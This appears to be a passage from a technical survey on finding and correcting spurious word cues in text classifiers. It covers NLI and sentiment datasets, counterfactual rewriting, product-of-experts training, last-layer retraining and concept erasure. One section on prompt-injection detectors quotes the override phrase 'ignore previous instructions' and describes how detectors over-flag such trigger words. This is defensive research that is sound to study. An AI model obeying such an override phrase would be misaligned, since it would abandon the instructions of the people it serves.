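Copying existing examples takes less work than writing new ones. In *No More Distractions*, Chen (2024) balanced ten of SNLI's most biased words by repeating examples whose label was unusual for the word. This made the training set 8.6% larger and raised ELECTRA-Small's accuracy from 89.1% to 89.7%. On test examples with an unusual label for "sleeping", accuracy rose from 85% to 89%. For "outdoors", it rose from 83% to 91% on examples with an unusual label but fell from 98% to 91% on those with the usual one. Chen doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the overall gain could be due to chance.

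Chen also attributes one error to the word "cat" in a pair that contains only "catch". ELECTRA processes "catch" as a single token, so the search probably matched letters instead of whole words, like the program that found "happy" in "unhappy".

### Filtering by training history

Some developers filter out examples without a list of suspicious words. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts examples by how a model's predictions for them change during training. It uses two numbers for each example:

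confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ(y)

variability: σ = √( (1/E) Σ (pₑ(y) − μ)² )

An example's confidence is the mean of pₑ(y) over the E passes through the training data, where pₑ(y) is the probability that the model gives the correct label after pass e. Its variability is the standard deviation of those probabilities. If they are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.55 and the variability is 0.26. Examples with high variability are called ambiguous. Those with low variability are called easy if confidence is high and hard if it is low.

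*Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2023) summarises the results on NLI data, where ambiguous examples contributed most to accuracy on out-of-distribution tests and hard ones often had the wrong label. Some easy examples are still useful because they help the model learn at all.

A contradiction containing "nobody" is probably easy to classify because that word strongly suggests the label. Keeping only ambiguous examples should therefore weaken such cues, and Gardner and colleagues found that it did when they compared ambiguous SNLI examples, balanced across the labels, with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words in the ambiguous set had significant z-scores, and even weak correlations were less common. The equal sizes matter because a smaller dataset has fewer significant correlations anyway. Each set contained only 24% of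 the training data, so this filtering discards most of the examples.

Hard examples are more of a problem. An entailment that contains "nobody" goes against a strong cue, so a model may keep getting it wrong, as it would a mislabelled example. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) looked at MultiNLI examples that a weak model had confidently misclassified. These examples fell in the hard group, which contains many labelling errors but also matters for out-of-distribution accuracy. Discarding the group would remove some of the best counterexamples to a cue along with the errors, so someone should read the examples first. Filtering can also make a classifier more dependent on a cue that nobody has noticed, as Ravichander and colleagues found with noisy labels.

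### How edits change a word's bias

Gardner and colleagues also worked out when editing texts removes a bias. Their theory covers tasks with two labels. An editor takes a text from a biased dataset, changes some words and gives the result whichever label is now correct. For a word that occurs in the edited text, two probabilities matter:

- e is the probability that the editor added the word.
- s, the edit sensitivity, is the probability that the label changed.

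Earlier, r was the fraction of examples that a biased writer discards when a certain word appears with one of the labels. The other label's share of the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − r). After editing, it becomes:

p = (1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r)

Let the bias be the difference between this share and one half. The formula then simplifies to:

bias after editing = bias before editing × (1 − e)(1 − 2s)

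The edited texts are therefore unbiased if the original data were unbiased, if e = 1 or if s = ½ (the paper's Proposition 1). An editor can't control the original bias, and achieving e = 1 for every word would mean adding each word to all the texts that lack it, so the practical advice is to change the label about half the time.

The table applies the formula with r = 0.5 to a word that the editor leaves in place (e = 0). The last column extends the theory to a training set that combines the edited texts with an equal number of originals.

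| Edit sensitivity s | Label's share in edited texts | Share in both sets together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.429 | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Changing the label half the time is best if the classifier trains only on the edited texts. If it also trains on the originals, always changing the label works better for suspicious words, because the bias in the edited texts then cancels the opposite bias in the originals.

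The proof assumes that words occur independently of one another and that the choice of words to edit is unrelated to whether the label changes. Human edits break both assumptions, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. Someone turning entailments into contradictions will often insert "not", which makes the word a stronger cue even if half of all edits change the label. Gardner and colleagues also acknowledge that a bad editing procedure could add bias to unbiased data. They treat the result as a guideline and advise monitoring both the edit sensitivity and the word statistics.

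The formula was tested on edited versions of two datasets from an earlier project. In BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity (s) of the words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions had a significant association with one answer, but almost none did in the edited questions. In the IMDb film reviews, the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals. This fits the formula, under which s = 1 reverses a bias without shrinking it. Words like "terrible" would be an exception, since editors add them to make a review negative and remove them to make it positive.

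Masking never changes the label, so s = 0. It also adds no ordinary words, so e = 0 for every word that remains. The formula therefore gives exactly the same bias as before. If "not" was a cue for contradiction, masking "sleeping" does not correct that bias.

The independence assumption fails badly for the mask symbol itself, because the program adds a mask only where a listed word stood, and those words are associated with particular labels. The program added every copy of the symbol, so e = 1 and the formula would wrongly predict no bias.

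### When people rewrite the examples

Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers make the smallest edit that would change the label. For film reviews, a worker might change "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raise the rating from 3 stars to 8. For NLI, workers rewrote either the hypothesis or the premise to fit each of the other two labels. Other workers checked the NLI pairs, and about 9% were discarded. The project cost $10,778.

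The table shows accuracy on original reviews before the slash and on rewritten ones after it.

| Training reviews | Word-based classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3% / 91.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

Training on both sets gave much better results on the rewritten reviews than training on 3,400 originals, and only slightly worse results on the originals. It also raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 80.0% to 85.1%. In the word-based classifier, "horror" and "romantic" lost their influence once both sets were included, as expected from the last row of the previous table for words that editors leave unchanged.

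On SNLI, a network that saw only the hypothesis scored 44.0% after training on the combined data. Kaushik and colleagues compare this with 69.0% for a network trained on 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, the same number as in the combined data, gave 60.2%, so the rewriting accounts for 16 points of the 25-point drop.

In another experiment, they deleted from the original reviews the words that workers had edited, leaving text that fits either label, and trained classifiers on what remained. Three of the five classifiers still labelled 58% to 60% of the original test reviews correctly, so the remaining words contained some cues. BERT did no better than guessing.

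Later results were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and rewritten NLI pairs. It did no better on MultiNLI than a model trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. This may be partly because small edits add little variety. The combined set had 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary SNLI data of the same size. Adding the rewritten pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but so would adding any other new pairs. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

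They also tested the models on an existing set of MultiNLI examples with "and false is not true" added to the end of every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained with the rewritten pairs did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found the likely cause. Hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" were even more likely to be contradictions in the rewritten data than in the originals. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, RoBERTa's accuracy was 55.7% after training with rewritten pairs and 63.3% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Kaushik and colleagues list "no" among the words that workers most often inserted into a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Workers evidently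 rely on negation when they edit a hypothesis to change its label, as they do when they write one from scratch.

Joshi and He also found that edits can teach a classifier to ignore words that matter. Suppose the hypothesis is "Two children are eating" and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". The two versions have different labels but differ only in the verb, so the classifier learns to rely on the verb. It may then miss a contradiction created by changing "two" to "three". In one experiment, RoBERTa trained on edits that only inserted words scored 55.0% on examples whose label depended on negation, compared with 69.3% after training on ordinary data. In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He proved that editing only some of the reliable features can be worse than editing none if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

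More varied edits helped, even when the number of examples stayed the same. But only small datasets and weaker models benefited. With more than about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data worked better. BERT gained half a point on MultiNLI from the rewritten pairs, while RoBERTa lost nearly four. A developer with a large dataset and a modern model therefore has less to gain from minimal edits by crowd workers. Freer rewrites may work better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews, and in some settings the rewritten reviews were better training data than human edits.

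### Rewriting with language models

Román Jaimes avoided the problem of inserted negations by changing only the premise. GPT-5 mini rewrote the premises of SNLI examples that contained the word pairs with the highest LF-LMI scores, changing as little as possible to make a different label apply. For example, the hypothesis "A tall human standing" is neutral if the premise mentions a man standing in front of a class, but becomes an entailment if the premise describes him as tall. Both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to approve each rewrite.

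This produced 14,631 rewritten pairs. Román Jaimes combined them with their originals and used them to fine-tune ELECTRA-Small, which he had already trained on SNLI. In one version, he also added 29,262 ordinary SNLI examples, randomly selected again for each pass through the data. The consistency score is the share of cases in which the model labels both the original and the rewritten pair correctly.

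| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and rewritten pairs | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Then the same plus ordinary examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary examples recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. Any developer who fine-tunes on a small corrective dataset can do the same with little extra effort.

The gain in consistency is harder to interpret because the test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, and the model may partly have learned how GPT-5 mini rewrites premises. Román Jaimes reports no results on HANS or another independent test.

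The balancing was also incomplete. In the test set, the share of "nobody is" examples labelled contradiction fell from 100% to 50%, which the paper calls chance level. But NLI has three labels, and the other 50% are entailments, so the phrase still rules out neutral. No rewritten pair is neutral, because the rewriting swapped entailments and contradictions and turned neutral pairs into one or the other. A classifier that recognised a rewritten premise could therefore rule out neutral without reading the hypothesis. The ordinary examples weaken this cue but don't remove it.

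The checking prompt could also distort labels, because it told the models to assume that any person, object or animal not mentioned in the premise does not exist. Under that rule, "The man has a dog" contradicts any premise that doesn't mention a dog, although most readers would call the pair neutral.

Having a language model write the hypotheses is riskier. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The language models repeated themselves far more than people do. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, and 92% of those are contradictions, which amounts to about a third of all GPT-4's contradictions. Mistral used "not" 8,068 times, 94% of them in contradictions.

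Some cues seem to come from the instructions. Two of the words most typical of Llama's neutral hypotheses, "Someone" and "catch", appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. The crowd workers' instructions probably had a similar effect.

Checking labels would not have revealed the problem, because the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied text, but developers should still run a hypothesis-only classifier on any generated data. If the hypotheses stay fixed, as in Román Jaimes's method, a premise-only classifier is also useful.

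### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Adding examples has worked well for a newer kind of classifier, which detects prompt injections. In these attacks, someone hides instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" in text that a language model will read. The classifiers are small and check the text first, but many learn to treat the word "ignore" itself as an attack. Li and Liu (2024) tested this in *InjecGuard* with 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three typical trigger words. Meta's PromptGuard accepted only 0.9% of them as harmless. The best of the four open detectors they tested accepted 56.6%.

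To correct their own detector, Li and Liu trained it once and fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged had to be a spurious cue. GPT-4o mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these texts included. The full training set had about 77,000 examples.

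| Training data | Harmless, with trigger words | Other harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus attacks in 17 formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Plus 1,000 harmless texts | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The second row shows the risk of adding examples with only one label. Li and Liu generated 435 attack examples to cover formats such as emails and spreadsheets. Adding them made the detector better at finding attacks but worse on harmless text with trigger words, presumably because the new attacks contained many of the same words.

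The 1,000 harmless texts more than reversed this loss. The detector became slightly better at catching attacks, even though these texts also have only one label and could have taught it that "ignore" is a sign of harmless text. An existing method for reducing shortcuts achieved almost the same accuracy on the trigger sentences, at 86.7%, but caught only 65.5% of attacks. Retraining from scratch was important, because accuracy on the trigger sentences reached just 68.1% when Li and Liu only fine-tuned the existing detector with the new texts included.

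The 87.3% may be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o mini wrote both the test sentences and the added training texts with a similar prompt. The gains on other harmless text and on attacks were measured on separate test sets, so they are better evidence that the correction worked. The final version of the paper calls the detector PIGuard (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) also report fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks after training a detector on generated examples.

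Finding cues one token at a time suits this task because the correct label for a lone token is always "harmless". A single word has no such obvious label in NLI or sentiment analysis. The method also can't find cues that consist of several words or depend on a mask's position.

### Words that deserve some influence

Full balancing can go too far if a word is useful evidence. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) gives the example of a rating such as "8/10" in a film review. A good rating can mislead a classifier if the review is negative, but it helps if the rest of the text is ambiguous.

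They tested this on IMDb reviews with a numerical rating. They replaced ratings of 7, 8 or 9 with one placeholder and deleted ratings of 2, 3 or 4. The placeholder alone predicted the sentiment with 90% accuracy. The table shows BERT's overall accuracy and its average accuracy over four equally weighted groups (positive and negative reviews, each with and without the placeholder).

| Method | All reviews | Average of groups |
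|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 56.3% |
| Placeholder removed | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| Groups balanced by dropping reviews | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| Reviews reweighted | 88.8% | 58.9% |
| Copies added, estimated effect | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| Copies added, no effect | 89.3% | 68.0% |

After ordinary training, BERT correctly classified only 5.8% of the negative reviews that had a good rating. Removing the placeholder raised this to 79.4% but lowered overall accuracy by ten points. Dropping reviews lowered it by about as much, and this form of reweighting had little effect.

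The last two rows show Bansal and Sharma's own method. They first estimate how much adding or removing a word would change the label if the rest of the text stayed the same. They then copy each text, add the word or remove it if it is already there, and change some of the copies' labels to match the estimate. If the effect is set to zero, every copy keeps its original label. Each text then appears with the same label once with the word and once without it, so the word's presence no longer predicts the label. This is the e = 1 condition from Proposition 1, which is easy to meet for one word but impractical for every word at once.

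Both versions kept overall accuracy high, but they helped the rare groups much less than removing the placeholder did. Using the estimated effect also worked no better here than assuming an effect of zero, though it did slightly better on a set of toxic comments, with 79.7% overall accuracy compared with 78.9%.

The estimates can also reproduce the annotators' prejudices. In the comment data, adding "gay" raised the estimated probability of a toxic label by 22 percentage points, more than the 15 points for "racist". Bansal and Sharma take this as a sign of bias in the labels. Copies labelled according to that estimate would teach the classifier the same bias, so a developer should set the effect to zero for identity words.

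## Changing the training objective or the model's representation

The repairs so far change the training data. A developer can also leave the texts and labels unchanged and either change how the classifier learns from them or remove the cue from the network's internal representation. These methods add no mask symbols to the text, so no mask pattern can reveal the label. However, most of them require someone to specify the cue first, as a list of words, a division of the examples into groups, or a second model that predicts from the cue alone.

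### A second model that takes over the cue

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small model that sees only the suspected cue, such as how many words the premise and hypothesis share. They then train the main model in combination with it. For each label, the combination multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one:

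p̂(k) = p(k) × b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) × b(j)

Here p is the main model's prediction, b is the cue-only model's, and p̂ is their combination, called a product of experts. The loss is −log p̂(y), where y is the correct label. Training adjusts only the main model, which later classifies new texts by itself.

In a constructed example, a hypothesis contains "sleeping", and the cue-only model assigns a probability of 90% to contradiction and 5% to each of the other two labels. Early in training, the main model assigns each label a probability of one third. The learning signal in the table is how steeply the loss falls as the correct label's raw score rises, which equals one minus that label's probability.

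| Correct label | Loss, ordinary training | Signal | Loss, product of experts | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Entailment | 1.10 | 0.67 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The contradiction, which fits the cue, now has about a seventh of its usual influence on the main model, while the entailment, which goes against the cue, has about 1.4 times its usual influence. The main model gains little by learning that "sleeping" suggests contradiction, because the cue-only model already supplies that information.

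Because the signal is smaller, the classifier can also learn less from a contradiction with "sleeping" about how premises and hypotheses relate. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively shrinks the training data.

The formula also assumes that the cue and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. One experiment tested what happens when they aren't by adding two tokens to MultiNLI hypotheses. The first token usually indicated the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. The cue-only model saw only the first. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the cue-only model's prediction. For example, to cancel a prediction of 80%, 10% and 10% across the three labels, the main model has to predict about 6%, 47% and 47%.

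In test examples with that warning token, the main model gave the label suggested by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for a model that ignores the first token. Training had turned the cue into evidence against the label it suggested, much as masking a word can create a new cue.

A variant avoids this by raising b(k) to a power that the main model sets for each example. The average rose to 34.5%, and accuracy on test data with random tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. But the main model can set the power to zero and learn the cue. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this and tuned its strength on the test data, so the results with the penalty may be too favourable.

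Giving less weight to examples that the cue-only model gets right is sometimes enough. With BERT, this reweighting raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for the product of experts. Reweighting works badly when a cue rules out one label but doesn't distinguish between the others. The cue-only model then gives the correct label a probability of about 50% in nearly every example, so the weights hardly differ. In a test with such a cue, reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy and the product of experts reached 77.3%.

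### Choosing the cue-only model

A developer without a list of cues can use a deliberately weak model, hoping it will learn only shortcuts. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tried this with a related loss in *Debiasing Masks*. Their masks switch off weights inside BERT and do not change the text. The table shows accuracy on HANS, which tests word overlap, and on MultiNLI entailments with a negation in the hypothesis.

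| Cue-only model | HANS | Entailments with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Two-layer BERT | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| Hypothesis-only model | 64.3% | 79.0% |

The two-layer model helped with overlap but made negation worse, while the hypothesis-only model helped a little with both. Researchers who use a weak model therefore still have to decide which cues matter. A product of experts can also strengthen a cue that its second model misses, as Ravichander and colleagues found with their hidden cues.

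A recent result on SNLI shows that readers can conclude little from a debiasing score alone. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-Small with help from a hypothesis-only model. Accuracy was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% for ordinary training. The share of predictions that agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

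Whether that fall is an improvement depends on how accurate the hypothesis-only model is. A perfect classifier would agree with that model exactly as often as the model is right. The paper gives the model's accuracy as 45.80% in one place and 57.7% in others. If 45.80% is correct, the new classifier agrees with the model about as often as a perfect classifier would. If 57.7% is correct, even the ordinary classifier agreed with the model too rarely, and the new training reduced agreement further.

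Despite its title, the paper doesn't multiply the two predictions. It weights each example by

w = 1 / (c^λ + ε)

where c is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, λ is 1.5 and ε is a small constant. The formula ignores whether the confident prediction is correct. An entailment containing "nobody" would therefore lose weight along with the contradictions, although it is just the kind of example that could correct the cue. Clark and colleagues' weights depend on the probability of the correct label, so they avoid this problem.

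The weights that Mathew lists don't follow from the formula either. Confidences of 0.38 and 0.91 should produce weights that differ by a factor of 3.7, but the listed weights differ by a factor of ten. The paper labels its comparison of values for λ as simulated. On 150 test pairs with a negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs that could easily be chance. The paper is weak evidence that the method reduces reliance on cues, though it suggests that this kind of weighting reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly.

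### Protecting the worst group

Another approach divides the examples into groups by label and cue. For "not" in NLI there are six groups, since each of the three labels can occur with or without the word. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which may hardly reflect a rare group such as neutral hypotheses with "not". Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss:

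L = max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(i)

The sum covers the n_g examples in group g. In practice, training gradually shifts weight towards the groups that are doing worst.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) has the same aim but changes much less of the network. It grew out of an image version of the masking problem. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on pictures with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and an object, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. The object determined the label, and the digit served as the cue. To test whether the networks had learned anything about the objects, the researchers blacked out the digit. But they realised that the black area could itself be a cue, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and so looks more like a blank area.

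They therefore left the pictures intact and trained a new final layer on examples in which the digit no longer predicted the label. The new layer usually classified the objects well, so the network had learned about them even where its old final layer relied on the digit. The exceptions were cases where the digit always matched the label and the object was much harder to recognise.

DFR applies the same steps as a repair:

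1. Train the whole classifier as usual on all the data.
2. Collect a small set in which every group has the same number of examples.
3. Discard the final layer and train a new one on this set, leaving the rest of the network fixed.

For a three-label BERT classifier, the last step fits only about 2,300 numbers.

The table shows worst-group accuracy before the slash and average accuracy after it. The groups depend on negation in MultiNLI and on mentions of eight identities in CivilComments. Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong.

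| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9% / 82.8% | 55.6% / 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% / 78.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% |
| DFR | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% / 81.4% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR performed nearly as well as Group DRO and needed group labels only for the validation data, whereas Group DRO also needs them for the training data. Just Train Twice trains without group labels, but its developers used them to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this is true of nearly all methods of this kind.

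These methods protect only the groups someone has defined. A classifier balanced for "not" could still rely on "sleeping". Researchers could also group masked text by label and by whether it contains [MASK], which might correct a classifier's reliance on the mask after training. None of the experiments described here tested this.

### Keeping words close to their pretrained meaning

The next method needs neither a list nor groups. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked at how fine-tuning changes the vector of a spurious word. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in RoBERTa included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing".

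Their remedy is a family of methods called NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language", which keep the network close to its pretrained state. One version adds a penalty for moving each token's vector v away from its pretrained value v₀, and another penalises changes to the network's parameters θ:

Σ cosine distance(v, v₀)

Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Two simpler versions freeze the pretrained network. The first trains only a new final layer, and the second also trains extra vectors, called prompts, that steer the frozen network.

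The first column of the table shows accuracy on reviews where the cue still works, and the second shows accuracy on ordinary reviews that contain "book" or "movie".

| Training | Cue works | Cue unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen network | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Frozen network with prompts | 94.2% | 92.9% |
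| DFR | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary, on unbiased reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The penalty on parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy with almost no drawback. It also did better than DFR, even though DFR trained its final layer on unbiased reviews. Chew and colleagues conclude that the cue had damaged the network's representation of the text, so a new final layer couldn't fully repair it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) likewise found that networks can discard useful information before the last layer, so they train the new classifier on features from all layers.

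The planted cues were unusually favourable to NFL, though, because they predicted the label perfectly in the training data and neither "book" nor "movie" has much to do with praise or complaint in ordinary English. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that NFL can't correct associations learned in pretraining. It might also do little about "nobody" in NLI, because a classifier can link the word's ordinary negative meaning to contradiction without changing the word's vector much.

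NFL could in principle help someone who still chooses to mask words. BERT's [MASK] starts out with no connection to any label, and a penalty on changing the network might make such a connection harder to learn. This is an inference, and the penalty would not stop BERT from guessing the hidden word from its context.

### Erasing a cue from the representation

Instead of discouraging the classifier from using a cue, a developer can try to remove the cue from the vectors it uses. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents a formula for doing this. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can predict a cue with a lower expected loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the average vector is the same with and without the cue. (The proof covers the usual convex losses.) The formula makes the averages equal:

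r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a text's vector and μ is the average vector. The formula subtracts μ from x, then applies W, which rescales the data to vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes that part. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the edit removes at most one direction for a cue that is either present or absent.

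A cue can remain even when the averages are equal. In a constructed example, a network represents each text by a single number. Texts without "not" always get 0. Texts with "not" get −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, which also averages 0. LEACE would change nothing, but anyone who sees the number can tell whether the text contains "not". Even just ranking the texts by this number would reveal something, since a random text with "not" scores lower than one without it 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about rankings in general.

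Erasure has its own version of the masking problem. It removes the cue in the form the developer measured, but the same information may survive in another form. A linear final layer can make only limited use of what survives, but if the erasure happens earlier, later nonlinear layers could recover the cue. Belrose and colleagues also describe erasing a cue at every layer in turn, and leave open whether a network trained under this constraint would learn to encode the cue nonlinearly.

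Erased information can also survive among examples that share a label. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, then measured the gap in how well an occupation classifier recognised men and women in the same job. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

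A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages over all biographies, but they can still differ within one occupation, such as surgery. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts this overall condition with a stricter one that applies within each class of the task. The refitting result also means that developers should measure bias again after any further training.

If a cue is strongly correlated with a label, erasing it can also remove useful information about the label. A later method, SPLINCE, is designed to prevent this by preserving the correlation between the vectors and the task's labels.

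### A direct comparison on two tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods in August 2026, using the patterns their pipeline had found and tested. For the product of experts, the cue-only model's only input was a list of the patterns in each text. A weighted version also gave rare combinations of pattern and label more influence. For DFR, the patterns defined the groups, so nobody had to label the groups by hand.

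The table shows BERT's results, averaged over three training runs. Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%. The worst group is the lowest-scoring of six groups in MultiNLI and of sixteen in CivilComments.

| Method | HANS | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 73.2% | 64.7% |
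| DFR | – | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| DFR, retraining the whole network | 56.8% | 68.6% | 67.0% |
| LEACE | 57.3% | 35.2% | 65.4% |

The weighted product of experts gained 12.58 points on HANS and lost at most 1.2 points of ordinary MultiNLI accuracy. LEACE lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points. On CivilComments the ranking reversed, and DFR did best. DFR roughly matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups, and average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The ranking also reversed with RoBERTa, which gained only 4.1 points on HANS because it started at 74.5%.

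Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the kinds of cue in each dataset. In NLI, the cues are patterns spread over three labels, and they think a new final layer is too simple to correct them all. In CivilComments, the main cues are mentions of identities, which all point towards the toxic label. The network already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so changing how the final layer weighs its features is enough.

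That can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues used DFR to raise worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by almost nine points. They balanced the groups for negation alone and used held-out examples, which they found worked much better than reusing training examples. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced nine patterns at once and used training examples. Their results with BERT were also unstable. When they followed the original DFR recipe more closely, MultiNLI accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% across three runs. DFR's failure on NLI may therefore be due more to how they applied it than to the task.

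LEACE's large loss also calls for caution, because erasing nine patterns removes at most nine directions, and erasing gender had lowered accuracy on biographies by only two points. Word overlap is much closer to the meaning of entailment than gender is to an occupation, which could explain part of the difference. But Ravuru and Srivastava also describe LEACE as an orthogonal projection, while its formula generally gives an oblique one to keep the change small. If their code used an orthogonal projection, it may have removed more than necessary.

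In another test, using LEACE to erase patterns tied to lists of sentiment words in IMDB reviews lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%, even though BERT hadn't depended on those patterns. A bad word list can therefore harm a classifier even when the text is left unchanged.

The best list also depends on the method. With DFR on CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 64.8% for the ten words with the highest PMI, all of them insults. With the product of experts, the insults did better, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%. For each of the eight identities, their patterns led the classifier to wrongly flag fewer harmless comments than the simpler lists did on average, but also to miss more toxic ones. They attribute this to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity.
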